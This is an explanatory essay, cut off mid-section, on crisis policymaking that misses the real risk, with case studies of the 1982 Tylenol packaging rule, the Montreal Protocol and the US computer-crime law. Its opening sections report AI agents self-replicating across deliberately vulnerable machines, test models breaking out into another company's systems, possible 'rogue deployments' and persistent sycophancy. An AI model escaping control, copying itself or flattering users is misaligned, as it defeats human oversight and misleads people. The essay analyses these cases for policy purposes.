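# Misdirected and overbroad policy responses to technology crises

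## What it means for a crisis response to miss the risk

Governments often write new rules soon after a frightening incident, such as a poisoning, a hijacking or a computer break-in. Some of these rules remove the danger. Others address only the particular form the incident took, or restrict many people who had nothing to do with it, and leave the danger roughly as it was. Since 1982 legislatures have faced this problem with drugs, dog breeds, guns, encryption, air travel and drones, and they now face it again with artificial intelligence. If AI programs began copying themselves across the internet and nobody could switch them off, governments might restrict the programs that people can see, such as the ones hobbyists run at home, and leave alone the development that made the self-copying programs dangerous.

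### Agents, models and where they run

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, with little human direction. It might search the web, write and run a program, or hand part of a job to another agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines agents in much the same way. The two main parts of an agent are a model, which a developer has trained on large amounts of data, and the software that connects the model to tools. A hobbyist who "builds an agent" usually writes only the software, and most of the agent's ability comes from somebody else's model.

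A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI usually keep theirs on servers they control and sell access, which they can also cut off. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the "weights") and run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. An ability found only in a few companies' models this year may therefore be available on private machines next year.

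Internal deployment is a company's use of its own models, often unreleased ones, inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be used there first. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe the safety risks. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change code or launch the training of other models, with no customers or outside researchers to notice a fault. Kwon and Casper compared four American and European regulatory frameworks from 2025 and found gaps in all of them. Under one proposed US federal law, enforcement would begin only when a company released a system externally. After OpenAI models under test broke into another company's systems, the law professor Klonick (2026) wrote in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* that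 most existing and proposed AI rules do not apply to internal deployment, where that breach began.

A rogue AI outbreak, finally, is a population of AI agents that copy themselves and obtain computing power without authorization. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "rogue replication" and stresses that the population outlasts its first members' task and that no single party has the authority to shut it down everywhere. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists four abilities this requires, including obtaining the model's own weights, installing them on new machines, and acquiring money or computing power.

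AI models can already do some of what escaping human control would require. In May 2026 Palisade Research published an experiment in which models hacked a chain of machines and copied themselves along it, although the researchers had made the machines vulnerable on purpose, as Live Science reported in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the independent evaluation group METR examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it robust. METR expected robustness to rise substantially within months. In October, Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical, but counted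 break-ins and breakouts from containment as things that had happened.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates loss-of-control scenarios as only weakly plausible so far, but still recommends continued monitoring. That is compatible with METR's finding. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining control, and a small deployment that a security team can find and delete falls well short of that.

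### Symptoms and causes

A symptom-level measure blocks the form the last incident took without changing what made it possible. A root-cause measure acts on a condition that would also produce different incidents in the future. If an AI agent escapes from a test through a software flaw, an order to patch that flaw is a symptom-level measure. A requirement to test dangerous models on machines with no route to the internet is a root-cause measure, because it would also hinder escapes through other flaws.

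To count as a "root" cause, a condition only has to be one that the next incident would also depend on. It doesn't have to be the deepest cause, because every cause has another behind it, and a legislature that waited for the deepest one would never act.

The deeper causes of AI failures may be impossible to fix for now. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, argues that when a model misbehaves in a way nobody asked for, its developer retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong. Its example is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, which persisted in August 2025, months after notorious cases that had ended in psychosis and suicide. The site campaigns against building superhuman AI, so its account is not neutral. But if it is even partly right, no government can order companies to fix the fault inside the model, and measures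 aimed at root causes will have to govern how companies test and contain their models, and which models they build at all.

### Three errors in one law

A response is misdirected if it targets people, tools or conduct that contribute little to the risk. It is overbroad if it catches much harmless or useful activity along with the harmful kind. It can also be too weak to change the risk much. The same law can be both too harsh and too soft, although people tend to treat these as opposites.

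Imagine a town where an electric scooter catches fire while charging in the hallway of an apartment building, and nine people die. Within a week the town council bans the town's 2,000 scooters from all residential buildings. Months later investigators trace the fire to battery packs from a single importer, who had left out a safety cut-off. The importer has sold 900 of these packs locally, 100 of them in scooters and 800 in electric bicycles and power tools.

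The ban is misdirected because it falls on riders, although the importer made the decision that caused the fire. It is overbroad because 1,900 of the 2,000 scooters it covers (95 percent) had sound batteries. It is also too weak, because it reaches only 100 of the 900 faulty packs (about 11 percent), and people are still charging the other 800 in their kitchens.

Fixing one of these errors does not fix the others. A ban on every rechargeable battery in town would cover all 900 packs, but it would also seriously burden everyone with a phone. Requiring the importer to print a warning label would target the right party and burden nobody else, but it would achieve almost nothing. Making a policy more severe does not help much either. If the council answered its critics by doubling the fine for scooter owners, the 800 other packs would be as dangerous as before.

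In *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis*, the political scientist Maor (2018) defines an overreaction as a policy that imposes costs without offsetting benefits, and an underreaction as one that yields a smaller net benefit than an alternative would have. By these definitions, the scooter ban could easily qualify as both. Sourbut expects the same mixture of overreaction in some respects and complacency in others with rogue AI if the public conflates different kinds of incident.

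A ban on hobbyists' agents after an outbreak could miss the risk, depending on where the copies came from. If they came from a company's own systems, the ban would be badly misdirected. The 2026 incidents point to this possibility, since Fortune (2026) reported that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models misbehaved during official tests. If the copies came from an open-weight model on somebody's home computer, the ban would be better targeted. Even then, a developer trained that model and chose to publish it, and a rule that applied only to hobbyists would not address either decision.

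### Five tests

Harshness is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a response, whether lawmakers wrote it in a panic, under pressure from lobbyists or after long study. Five questions are more useful for judging a response.

1. Does the rule act on a cause of future incidents? One way to check is to picture the next incident with a different culprit, place and tool, and ask whether the rule would still matter. The scooter ban fails, since the next fire may start in a cordless drill. Rules on the organizations that use AI agents would pass in part. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists caps on the number of agents, limits on their total spending, and keeping to models below a dangerous level of capability. It also places rogue replication at the edge of what such measures can address, because finding out where that level lies is mostly work for frontier companies and safety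 researchers.

2. How much harmless activity does it catch? The answer is never zero. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, treats every rule as a generalization that is likely to fit some cases badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults on. So the useful question is how much, and at what cost. Dual-use technology, which serves both harmful and legitimate purposes, makes the cost higher. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* warns that restricting a model's offensive capabilities may also degrade beneficial ones, and a program that finds security holes is an obvious case, since defenders need it as much as thieves do.

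3. What does it miss? Schauer's example is a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign, which excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, admits bears and pigs. Schauer adds that an official who lets in the guide dog seems to claim less power than one who stretches the rule to cover bears. If so, officials can soften an overbroad law at its edges more easily than they can fill a gap in it. The drafting matters here too. A list-based rule names the banned items, such as particular drugs or models, and misses whatever is not yet on the list. A capability-based rule covers anything able to produce a stated effect, so it misses less, but somebody has to judge what counts.

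4. Does the harm move elsewhere? Displacement is the movement of a harm to another place, product or method after a rule blocks one route. If 40 of the 100 riders with faulty packs buy an electric bicycle with a pack from the same importer, the ban has taken 60 dangerous packs out of apartments instead of 100. Scooter fires would still fall to zero, and the council could truthfully announce it, which is why the thing to count is fires. AI offers similar exits. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that companies may come to release less of their work anyway, to keep a competitive advantage. A law whose duties begin only at release would give them one more reason to do so.

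5. Do lawmakers correct the rule when evidence arrives? *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, rejects the choice between passing bad rules now and waiting too long, on the ground that governments get more than one shot. They do in principle. Klonick is less hopeful about practice and points to the cookie notices on websites: many people know that they achieve little, yet assembling a majority to replace them is much harder than starting from nothing would have been. One partial remedy is a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

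### When a crude rule is reasonable

A symptom-level measure can still be justified. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk ineffective or unnecessary rules if they act before the evidence is strong, and serious harm if they wait. On the second day after the fire, nobody in the imagined town has heard of the importer. Banning indoor scooter charging for ninety days while investigators take the batteries apart would cause riders some inconvenience and might save lives. The same ban without an end date or an investigation would be much harder to defend, even though the two look alike on the second day.

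Maor goes further and argues that governments sometimes choose a disproportionate response deliberately, and that it can succeed. Within a month of the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, the US Congress set aside $700 billion to rescue the banking system. The response was deliberately fast and large because nobody could tell during the panic what the banks' assets were worth. Once the banks and the economy had stabilized, Congress cut the sum to $475 billion. This crude measure was later corrected, but it is a favorable example for the general argument. Congress can lower a spending limit fairly easily, whereas a ban is harder to reverse because it soon has inspectors, compliance departments and firms that profit from it.

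"It was only a stopgap" could also become an excuse for any blunder. Maor sets a demanding standard for showing that a disproportionate response was a choice. Researchers need evidence that policymakers themselves saw the response as disproportionate, set it at a level very likely to make it so, and debated the decision carefully. An end date in the policy's original text is useful evidence of this kind because nobody can add it in hindsight.

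### Which cases people remember

Well-known failures are a biased sample of crisis responses, so collecting examples of bad laws cannot show how often governments respond badly. Foolish rules produce court cases, angry victims and books, but when a rule prevents the next disaster, there is no event to write about.

Research on crises has a similar selection problem. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) studied oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, and they acknowledge that they picked cases in which some regulatory change typically followed. They also cite earlier work that found the claim "crises spur regulation" was so widely held that hardly anyone had tested it. Some crises change little, and they tentatively offer mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as examples. Some major rules, such as the US acid rain program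 of 1990, arrived without a crisis. *Policy Shock*, the volume that includes their chapter, describes responses ranging from cosmetic cover for inaction to stronger incentives and tighter standards. A famous failure can still show in detail how a particular error comes about, which is useful to anyone trying to avoid it.

Hindsight distorts the picture in a second way, by making the cause seem obvious. The council's ban looks obtuse to anyone who has read about the scooter fire and knows about the importer, but the council did not know about the importer. Real causes are usually less clear, and people can disagree about them even when the basic facts are public. Eight days after OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in, Klonick described three rival explanations. Enthusiasts thought it had happened because the models were so good. People worried about human extinction agreed, and wanted an international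 ban on superintelligent AI. Security specialists blamed the company, which had lowered the models' guardrails for the test and, in their view, built a poor enclosure. Klonick sides with the specialists and would regulate testing and containment. A legislator who had to vote that week could have found a respectable expert to support any of the three, and a fair judgment of the vote has to take that into account.

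## Tylenol tampering and ozone depletion, two responses that reached the cause

American drug regulators faced this kind of uncertainty in the autumn of 1982, when an unknown person was putting cyanide into Tylenol. They wrote a rule in about five weeks, and it is still in force. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer, while scientists were still working out what had caused the hole over Antarctica. Both responses addressed a cause, although each took more than one attempt.

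### Seven deaths and a packaging rule

On September 29, 1982, Adam Janus, a 27-year-old living near Chicago, bought Extra-Strength Tylenol at a supermarket, took two capsules and died, according to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020). Within days, seven people in the area had died. The manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson's McNeil Consumer Products, at first withdrew only the two production lots linked to deaths, along with Extra-Strength capsules around Chicago. Then a man in Oroville, California, fell ill, and his bottle turned out to contain strychnine. On October 5, McNeil told retailers nationwide to remove all Tylenol capsules, a recall that cost about $100 million.

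The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, soon ruled out poisoning at the factories. Its commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, explained why to a House subcommittee on October 15 (testimony filed with Ziegler, 1983). The poisoned capsules came from two plants, in Pennsylvania and Texas, but all the deaths had occurred around Chicago within three days. Cyanide begins to break down a gelatin capsule after six or seven days, and the capsules from the victims' bottles had only started to deteriorate. Somebody had therefore poisoned them after they left the plants, most likely after they reached the shops.

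The packaging made this easy. The bottles had snap-on tops and came in unsealed cartons, which met every federal requirement of the time, as the FDA later acknowledged in *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994). Anyone could have tampered with many other medicines in the same way. Regulators could fix this weakness without knowing who had exploited it. That mattered because prosecutors have never charged anyone with the murders, including a man named Lewis who, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 1982 Tylenol Terror Shattered American Consumer Innocence*, sent Johnson & Johnson a letter demanding $1 million to stop the killing.

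Local governments acted first. Chicago banned the sale of all Tylenol products, which treated only a symptom, since the next poisoner could have picked another brand. Cook County, which includes Chicago, adopted a better measure on October 4, when it required sealed containers for all nonprescription drugs. The next day the US health secretary asked the FDA for a national rule. The agency worked with the Proprietary Association, the drug makers' trade group, whose technical committee reviewed the packaging then available.

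The rule, which appeared on November 5, required most nonprescription drugs to have an indicator or barrier that would visibly show whether someone had opened the package, and a label telling buyers what to look for. The FDA listed eleven methods, such as film wrappers and breakable caps, but let manufacturers invent others that achieved the same result. A seal made of easily obtainable material also had to carry a distinctive design, so that a poisoner could not replace it with ordinary tape.

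The FDA limited the burden in several ways. It exempted skin products, toothpaste and insulin, where tampering seemed less likely or less harmful. Capsules and liquids had to comply by February 1983 and tablets by May, and shops had until February 1984 to clear old stock. The FDA staggered the deadlines because manufacturers often had to order packaging machines specially, and it feared that a single early deadline would make producers of low-risk and high-risk products compete for them. It also overrode differing state and local packaging rules, including Cook County's, to keep drugs available nationwide.

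### The capsule problem

A two-piece hard gelatin capsule can be pulled apart and put back together, so a poisoner who got past the outer packaging could still hide poison inside. In February 1986 a woman in Westchester County, New York, died after taking poisoned Tylenol. More than a dozen states temporarily banned the brand, according to Crime Library, which cites Newsweek. Johnson & Johnson replaced the capsules with caplets, which are solid, capsule-shaped tablets.

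Two more people died that year in Washington State after taking poisoned Excedrin, another painkiller. Stella Nickell had poisoned the capsules to make her husband's killing look random, according to Pharmacy Times' *Changes in the Law Result From OTC Drug Product Tampering*. In 1989 the FDA responded by requiring two-piece capsules to have either two protective packaging features, or one such feature and a seal on the capsule itself.

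Even this failed in 1991, when two people in Washington State died from cyanide in what looked like packets of Sudafed, a cold remedy. The packaging had shown signs of tampering, as designed. Someone had cut the foil backing, the lot numbers on the card and the carton did not match, and the capsules were too large and lacked the brand name, but the victims still took them. The FDA's final rule of the same title (1998) required a seal on every two-piece capsule and changed the official term from "tamper-resistant" to "tamper-evident", because a broken seal protects only a buyer who notices it. The requirements were still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

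The FDA considered banning the capsules but decided against it because many people find them easier to swallow than tablets, some drugs are unstable in tablet form, and a ban might have led buyers to stop checking other products. That decision kept the rule from becoming overbroad, but the rule still relied on buyers to check for tampering. Johnson & Johnson's caplets relied on those checks much less, so the company's remedy was more thorough than the FDA's, although it covered only the company's own products.

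It is hard to say how much the packaging achieved. The FDA concluded in 1998 that its first rule had reduced the risk significantly, but the agency was judging its own work. As of 1994, every known death from a contaminated nonprescription drug had involved two-piece capsules, which suggests that killers had not switched to tablets or liquids. The numbers are small, with seven deaths in 1982, three in 1986 and two in 1991, so chance could explain part of the pattern.

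### Tampering law and copycats

Congress took longer than the FDA. Ronald Reagan explained in a statement on the new Federal Anti-Tampering Act (Reagan Library, 1983) that federal jurisdiction over product tampering had been doubtful and that federal law had treated it only as a misdemeanor. The act allowed life imprisonment if a victim died. Reagan had vetoed an earlier bill in January 1983, chiefly over other provisions, but in his veto message, printed in the Congressional Record, he also criticized the tampering section for covering acts in an injured consumer's own home. The new act did not deter Nickell, who committed the murders less than three years after it passed and became the first person sentenced under it.

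A wave of copycat reports followed the Chicago deaths. Time's *Copycats Are on the Prowl* reported 270 suspected tamperings in a month, of which the FDA considered only 36 real. Later accounts, including Smithsonian Magazine's, repeat the larger number as though all the cases were genuine. The FDA's November rule, in the Ziegler file, also mentions about 270 incidents, but these were deaths and illnesses that people thought might be connected with Tylenol, and the agency had found no further cyanide poisonings among them.

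FDA figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Pepsi Case Was Quick to Tamper With Public Mind* (1993) show the same gap between reports and real cases in later years.

| Year | Complaints | Verified tampering | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 874 | 137 | 16% |
| 1986 | 1,714 | 166 | 10% |
| 1992 | 230 | 48 | 21% |

Complaints rose and fell with news coverage. According to *Product Tampering*, an encyclopedia entry, monthly reports jumped from 20 to 200 in 1984 after a story about pins and needles in Girl Scout cookies, then fell to 10 once the coverage stopped. An FDA spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that none of the roughly 500 copycat cookie claims had been confirmed. Verified cases are a better measure of actual tampering, and they fell by almost two thirds between 1983 and 1992. But they were higher in 1986 than in 1983, even though every shop had the new packaging by then.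 Publicity therefore probably affected real tampering as well as false reports.

### From spray cans to a treaty

Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air roughly 10 to 50 kilometers up, absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal Nature that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would deplete it. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents because they do not burn and react with almost nothing. For the same reason they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then reacts with ozone (O₃) in two steps:

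Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged, so it can destroy thousands more ozone molecules. The loss is worst over Antarctica. A ring of winds there traps very cold air, and reactions involving cloud particles in that air speed up the destruction, as the US atmospheric agency NOAA (2026) explains.

In 1978 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in most aerosol sprays but did not restrict their use in refrigeration, foams and solvents. Spray cans were the most familiar use and the cheapest to change, since pumps, roll-on sticks and other propellants already existed. They also made up around half of American CFC use, so the ban cut emissions substantially. But the damage depended on the total amount of chlorine reaching the stratosphere, whether it came from hairspray or a scrapped refrigerator, and by the mid-1980s growth in other uses was pushing world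 CFC production up again.

In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen steeply since the 1970s. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, while research aircraft were still flying into the ozone hole to find its cause. The treaty therefore rested on the general case against CFCs, and the hole was explained later. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) describes human-made chemicals as the primary cause of the ozone hole.

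### How the Montreal Protocol works

The 1987 treaty capped each industrialized country's production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels rather than banning them, and lowered the cap in steps to half that level by the end of the 1990s. It also froze production of three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not meet its cap by closing a factory and buying the same chemicals abroad. Each chemical counted in proportion to the ozone it destroys, so a ton of CFC-113, a solvent, counted as 0.8 tons of CFC-11, which was used in foams. Governments could start with the uses that were easiest to replace and keep CFCs longer where they had no good alternative, a choice the aerosol ban had made for them in advance.

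The Montreal Protocol is a list-based rule with a procedure for updating the list. The parties can tighten the schedule for any chemical already on it. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough (with majorities among both richer and poorer countries), and the change binds every party without further ratification. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production in industrialized countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen two years later they brought the date forward to 1996. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

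Trade limits gave countries a reason to join the treaty. Parties may not trade the listed chemicals with countries outside it unless those countries show that they comply anyway. Without this provision, a manufacturer could have moved to a country that had not joined and sold to everyone else. As membership grew, staying outside meant losing most suppliers and customers.

Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, help from a Multilateral Fund financed by richer countries. The fund pays the extra cost of complying, such as the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory. China and India, whose refrigerator industries were growing quickly, did not join the protocol in 1987 but joined after the parties had agreed to create the fund. Every country has since ratified the protocol, as the World Meteorological Organization notes in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms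 long-term recovery trend*.

The phase-out also shifted some of the harm from the ozone layer to the climate. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete it but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the parties agreed to phase down HFCs too, this time to protect the climate. The WMO has counted 164 ratifications of the amendment. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the HFC phase-down will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

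### Recovery so far

The official 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if policies stayed in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page lists the next assessment's executive summary and gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the full report. On November 4, 2026, NOAA and NASA scientists still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century.

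The hole's size in a single year is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the difference to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. The 2026 hole could have been up to about 3.5 million square kilometers larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. The level of those chemicals is a better measure of progress. The WMO reports that it has fallen over Antarctica by about a third since 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared.

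The treaty's caps exempt "feedstocks", chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that little would escape. The International Ozone Commission reports larger emissions than expected. According to new research covered in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), these leaks, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

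### Luck and design

People often credit the Montreal Protocol's success to the small number of CFC producers. In the 1980s five companies made nearly all American CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. Governments could control a few factories instead of inspecting hundreds of millions of refrigerators. They were lucky that production was so concentrated, but they still had to choose to regulate producers. They could have regulated products instead, as the aerosol ban did. The FDA made a similar choice in 1982 when it required manufacturers to seal packages rather than asking shops to guard their shelves.

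The availability of substitutes explains the Tylenol response better than the ozone one. Film wrappers and blister packs were already on the market in 1982, but in 1987 nobody could buy a good replacement for the CFCs in an ordinary refrigerator. DuPont had cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. The cap on CFCs was deliberately set to fall, which gave companies a reason to invest in alternatives, but it was partly luck that chemists then found replacements safe enough for a kitchen.

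CFCs are also easy to measure. They last for decades and spread through the whole atmosphere, so a modest number of stations can detect cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. It was luck that CFCs have these properties, but the stations exist because governments pay for them. In September 2026 the WMO warned that the network was shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The FDA had no comparable way to monitor tampering. Complaints followed news coverage, and gaps in the packaging rule were often discovered only after people had died.

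Manufacturers also stood to gain. DuPont resisted CFC controls for about a decade before it supported an international limit in 1986. A worldwide phase-out would bind its competitors equally and create a market for newer, more expensive chemicals. But DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after governments adopted the protocol, so the prospect of profit explains the speed of the phase-out better than it explains the protocol. Drug makers supported the packaging rule because they needed to restore public confidence and because one federal standard was easier to meet than a different rule in every county. Incumbents often profit from emergency rules, but in these two cases the products they wanted to sell also reduced the danger.

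Of the features of these two responses, the procedure for correcting mistakes depended least on luck. The FDA tightened its capsule rule after the deaths of 1986 and again after those of 1991, taking about three years the first time and almost eight the second. The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to review the controls at least every four years using new scientific assessments, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

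## The hacker panic of 1983 and the US anti-hacking law

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the American law against computer break-ins has no schedule for review. Congress passed it in 1984, after alarm about teenage hackers in the summer of 1983, and widened it at least five times by 2008. Judges and prosecutors did most of the narrowing, long after the alarm had passed.

### A film and a cancer hospital

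*WarGames* opened in American cinemas on June 3, 1983. In the film, a teenager with a home computer and a telephone line breaks into a military system while looking for games and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next day. The following Wednesday he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. According to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, Vessey told him a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Specialists already knew this. Willis Ware, a computer scientist who advised the screenwriters, had warned the Defense Department about intrusions for years, to little effect.

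Few viewers of *WarGames* could check the film against their own experience. Only 8 percent of American households had a computer in 1984, according to a Census Bureau measure in the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*. The media scholar Stephanie Schulte, who studied the film's influence in "The WarGames Scenario", writes that most Americans learned about the internet from popular culture and the news before they used it (quoted in This Cage Is Worms' *Meryl Alper on Citations and Elision*, 2016). *Is this a game, or is it real?* notes that every major news organization asked officials whether the plot could really happen, and that Schulte calls the reaction a "media panic".

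Reporters soon had a real case in the 414s, a group of young computer enthusiasts in Milwaukee who named themselves after the local area code. They had been dialing into computers around the country to look for games. On May 9, more than three weeks before the film opened, one of them puzzled an employee of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons research center, by asking which games its system had. Many of the computers they entered still used the passwords printed in their manuals, according to Kalat's *Nervous System*. The Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York had chosen "test" as both username and password. The 414s got in on June 3 and deleted payment records while trying to erase the traces of their visit, causing about $1,500 of damage. The FBI put a Star Trek game on the hospital's system as bait and traced the callers when they came back to play.

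Lawmakers in Washington emphasized what the 414s could have done. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), wrote that the group had been able to alter the radiation treatment levels of 6,000 past and present patients. If so, a stranger could have reached those records by guessing a four-letter password, and the hospital's weak security was a large part of the danger.

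On September 26, 1983, the House Committee on Science and Technology heard from Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s who had immunity from prosecution, and from the Los Alamos official whose safeguards he had bypassed. Lawmakers also watched clips from *WarGames* at their hearings, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018). No federal offense clearly fitted what the group had done. Two older members pleaded guilty in 1984 to making harassing telephone calls.

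The panic mostly revived an old proposal, a computer-crime bill that Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced in 1977. The bill had stalled partly because other lawmakers thought it extended federal power too far. In *Computer Crime* (1986), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that the importance of teenage hackers had been overblown. Many of their break-ins had done little damage or could have been prevented by simple safeguards such as better passwords. Dishonest or disgruntled employees with authorized access were a far greater risk.

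### A directive about computers and a law about intruders

The government responded in two ways. Reagan's question led to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which he signed on September 17, 1984. It addressed a root cause, the insecurity of government computers, and better protection would work against spies and thieves as well as hackers. But its drafter, a former official of the National Security Agency (NSA), put that agency in charge. The NSA's main business was foreign surveillance, and critics feared that it would supervise civilian and even private computers.

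Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led the opposition. His Computer Security Act of 1987 gave responsibility for the government's unclassified computers to a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, and required agencies to train staff and write security plans. The act kept the purpose of NSDD-145 but removed its overbroad part. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush replaced the directive with one limited to national security systems. But agencies were slow to do the work the act required. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, whose inspector general had complained for years about its security, disclosed that intruders had taken records on more than 21 million people.

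The criminal law, which Reagan signed in October 1984, created three narrow offenses. It became a felony to obtain classified information from a computer without authorization, and a misdemeanor to obtain financial records from banks or credit agencies, or to trespass in a federal computer. Senate negotiators had insisted on deleting two broader sections, which would have covered much of the private sector.

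The 1984 law punished computer intruders but did not require companies to change weak passwords such as "test". After the Tylenol deaths, by contrast, regulators had made manufacturers seal their bottles while the police looked for the poisoner. In 1986 the Senate Judiciary Committee strongly agreed with a survey of companies and public agencies that the most effective remedy was for computer owners to protect their systems better, but it left that to the owners. The 1984 law therefore mostly addressed a symptom, and it was somewhat misdirected because insiders posed the larger risk. It could still deter some intruders, and it gave prosecutors a better charge than telephone harassment.

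### How three offenses became a general law

| Year | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Three offenses covering classified information, financial records and federal computers |
| 1986 | Adds computer fraud, damage to data and trafficking in passwords |
| 1994 | Extends the damage offense to harmful programs and lets victims sue |
| 1996 | Covers information of any kind on a "protected computer" |
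| 2001 | Raises penalties and adds foreign computers that affect US commerce |
| 2008 | Drops the requirement that information theft involve an interstate or foreign communication |

The 1986 amendments, which gave the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act its present name, were fairly careful. The Senate committee refused calls to make the statute as sweeping as possible. It limited the new fraud and damage offenses to computers used by the federal government or financial institutions, and to crimes involving computers in different states. It also declined to criminalize government employees for looking at files in their own department that they weren't authorized to see, partly because two senators worried about the effect on whistleblowers. The password offense, a forerunner of later laws against hacking tools, required an intent to defraud.

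Ten years later Congress removed most of these limits. The new term "protected computer" included any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996) gave a good reason for part of the change. In 1994 a 16-year-old in Britain had broken into a US Air Force laboratory, and the existing damage offense did not cover computers used in foreign communications. But the committee also wanted to protect the privacy of information on private computers generally, and it counted merely reading information as "obtaining" it.

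In 1996 this definition already covered many computers. As homes, shops and telephones went online, it came to cover nearly every computer, without another vote in Congress. It could now be a federal crime to read almost anything on almost any connected computer without authorization, which the Act doesn't define.

### What "authorization" means

The Act distinguishes between two kinds of wrongdoer. A person acts "without authorization" if they have no permission to use the computer at all, as when a hospital clerk guesses a stranger's password to read that person's email. A person "exceeds authorized access" if they may use the computer but obtain or alter information on it without being entitled to, as when a clerk gets from the billing system into locked medical files.

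The law is less clear if the clerk is allowed to open a file but does so to gossip about a neighbor. The 1984 law had referred to people who used their access for unauthorized purposes. In 1986 Congress replaced that wording with "exceeds authorized access", which the Senate committee described as a simplification. Courts then disagreed for decades about whether a person's purpose still mattered.

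In 2003, the law professor Orin Kerr drew an influential distinction between restricting a computer's use by code, such as a password, and by contract, such as terms of service. He argued that only getting around a code restriction should be a crime. If violating terms of service were also a crime, lying about one's height on a dating site that forbids it could be a federal offense, and website owners would in effect be writing criminal law.

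Shared passwords are a harder case because the system accepts the borrower's login. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) repeats a test he proposed in 2016. Under this test, the borrower is authorized only while acting as the account holder's agent, in the legal sense of acting on the holder's behalf. He compares this to lending an employee a house key so that they can feed the pets.

### From MySpace to the Supreme Court

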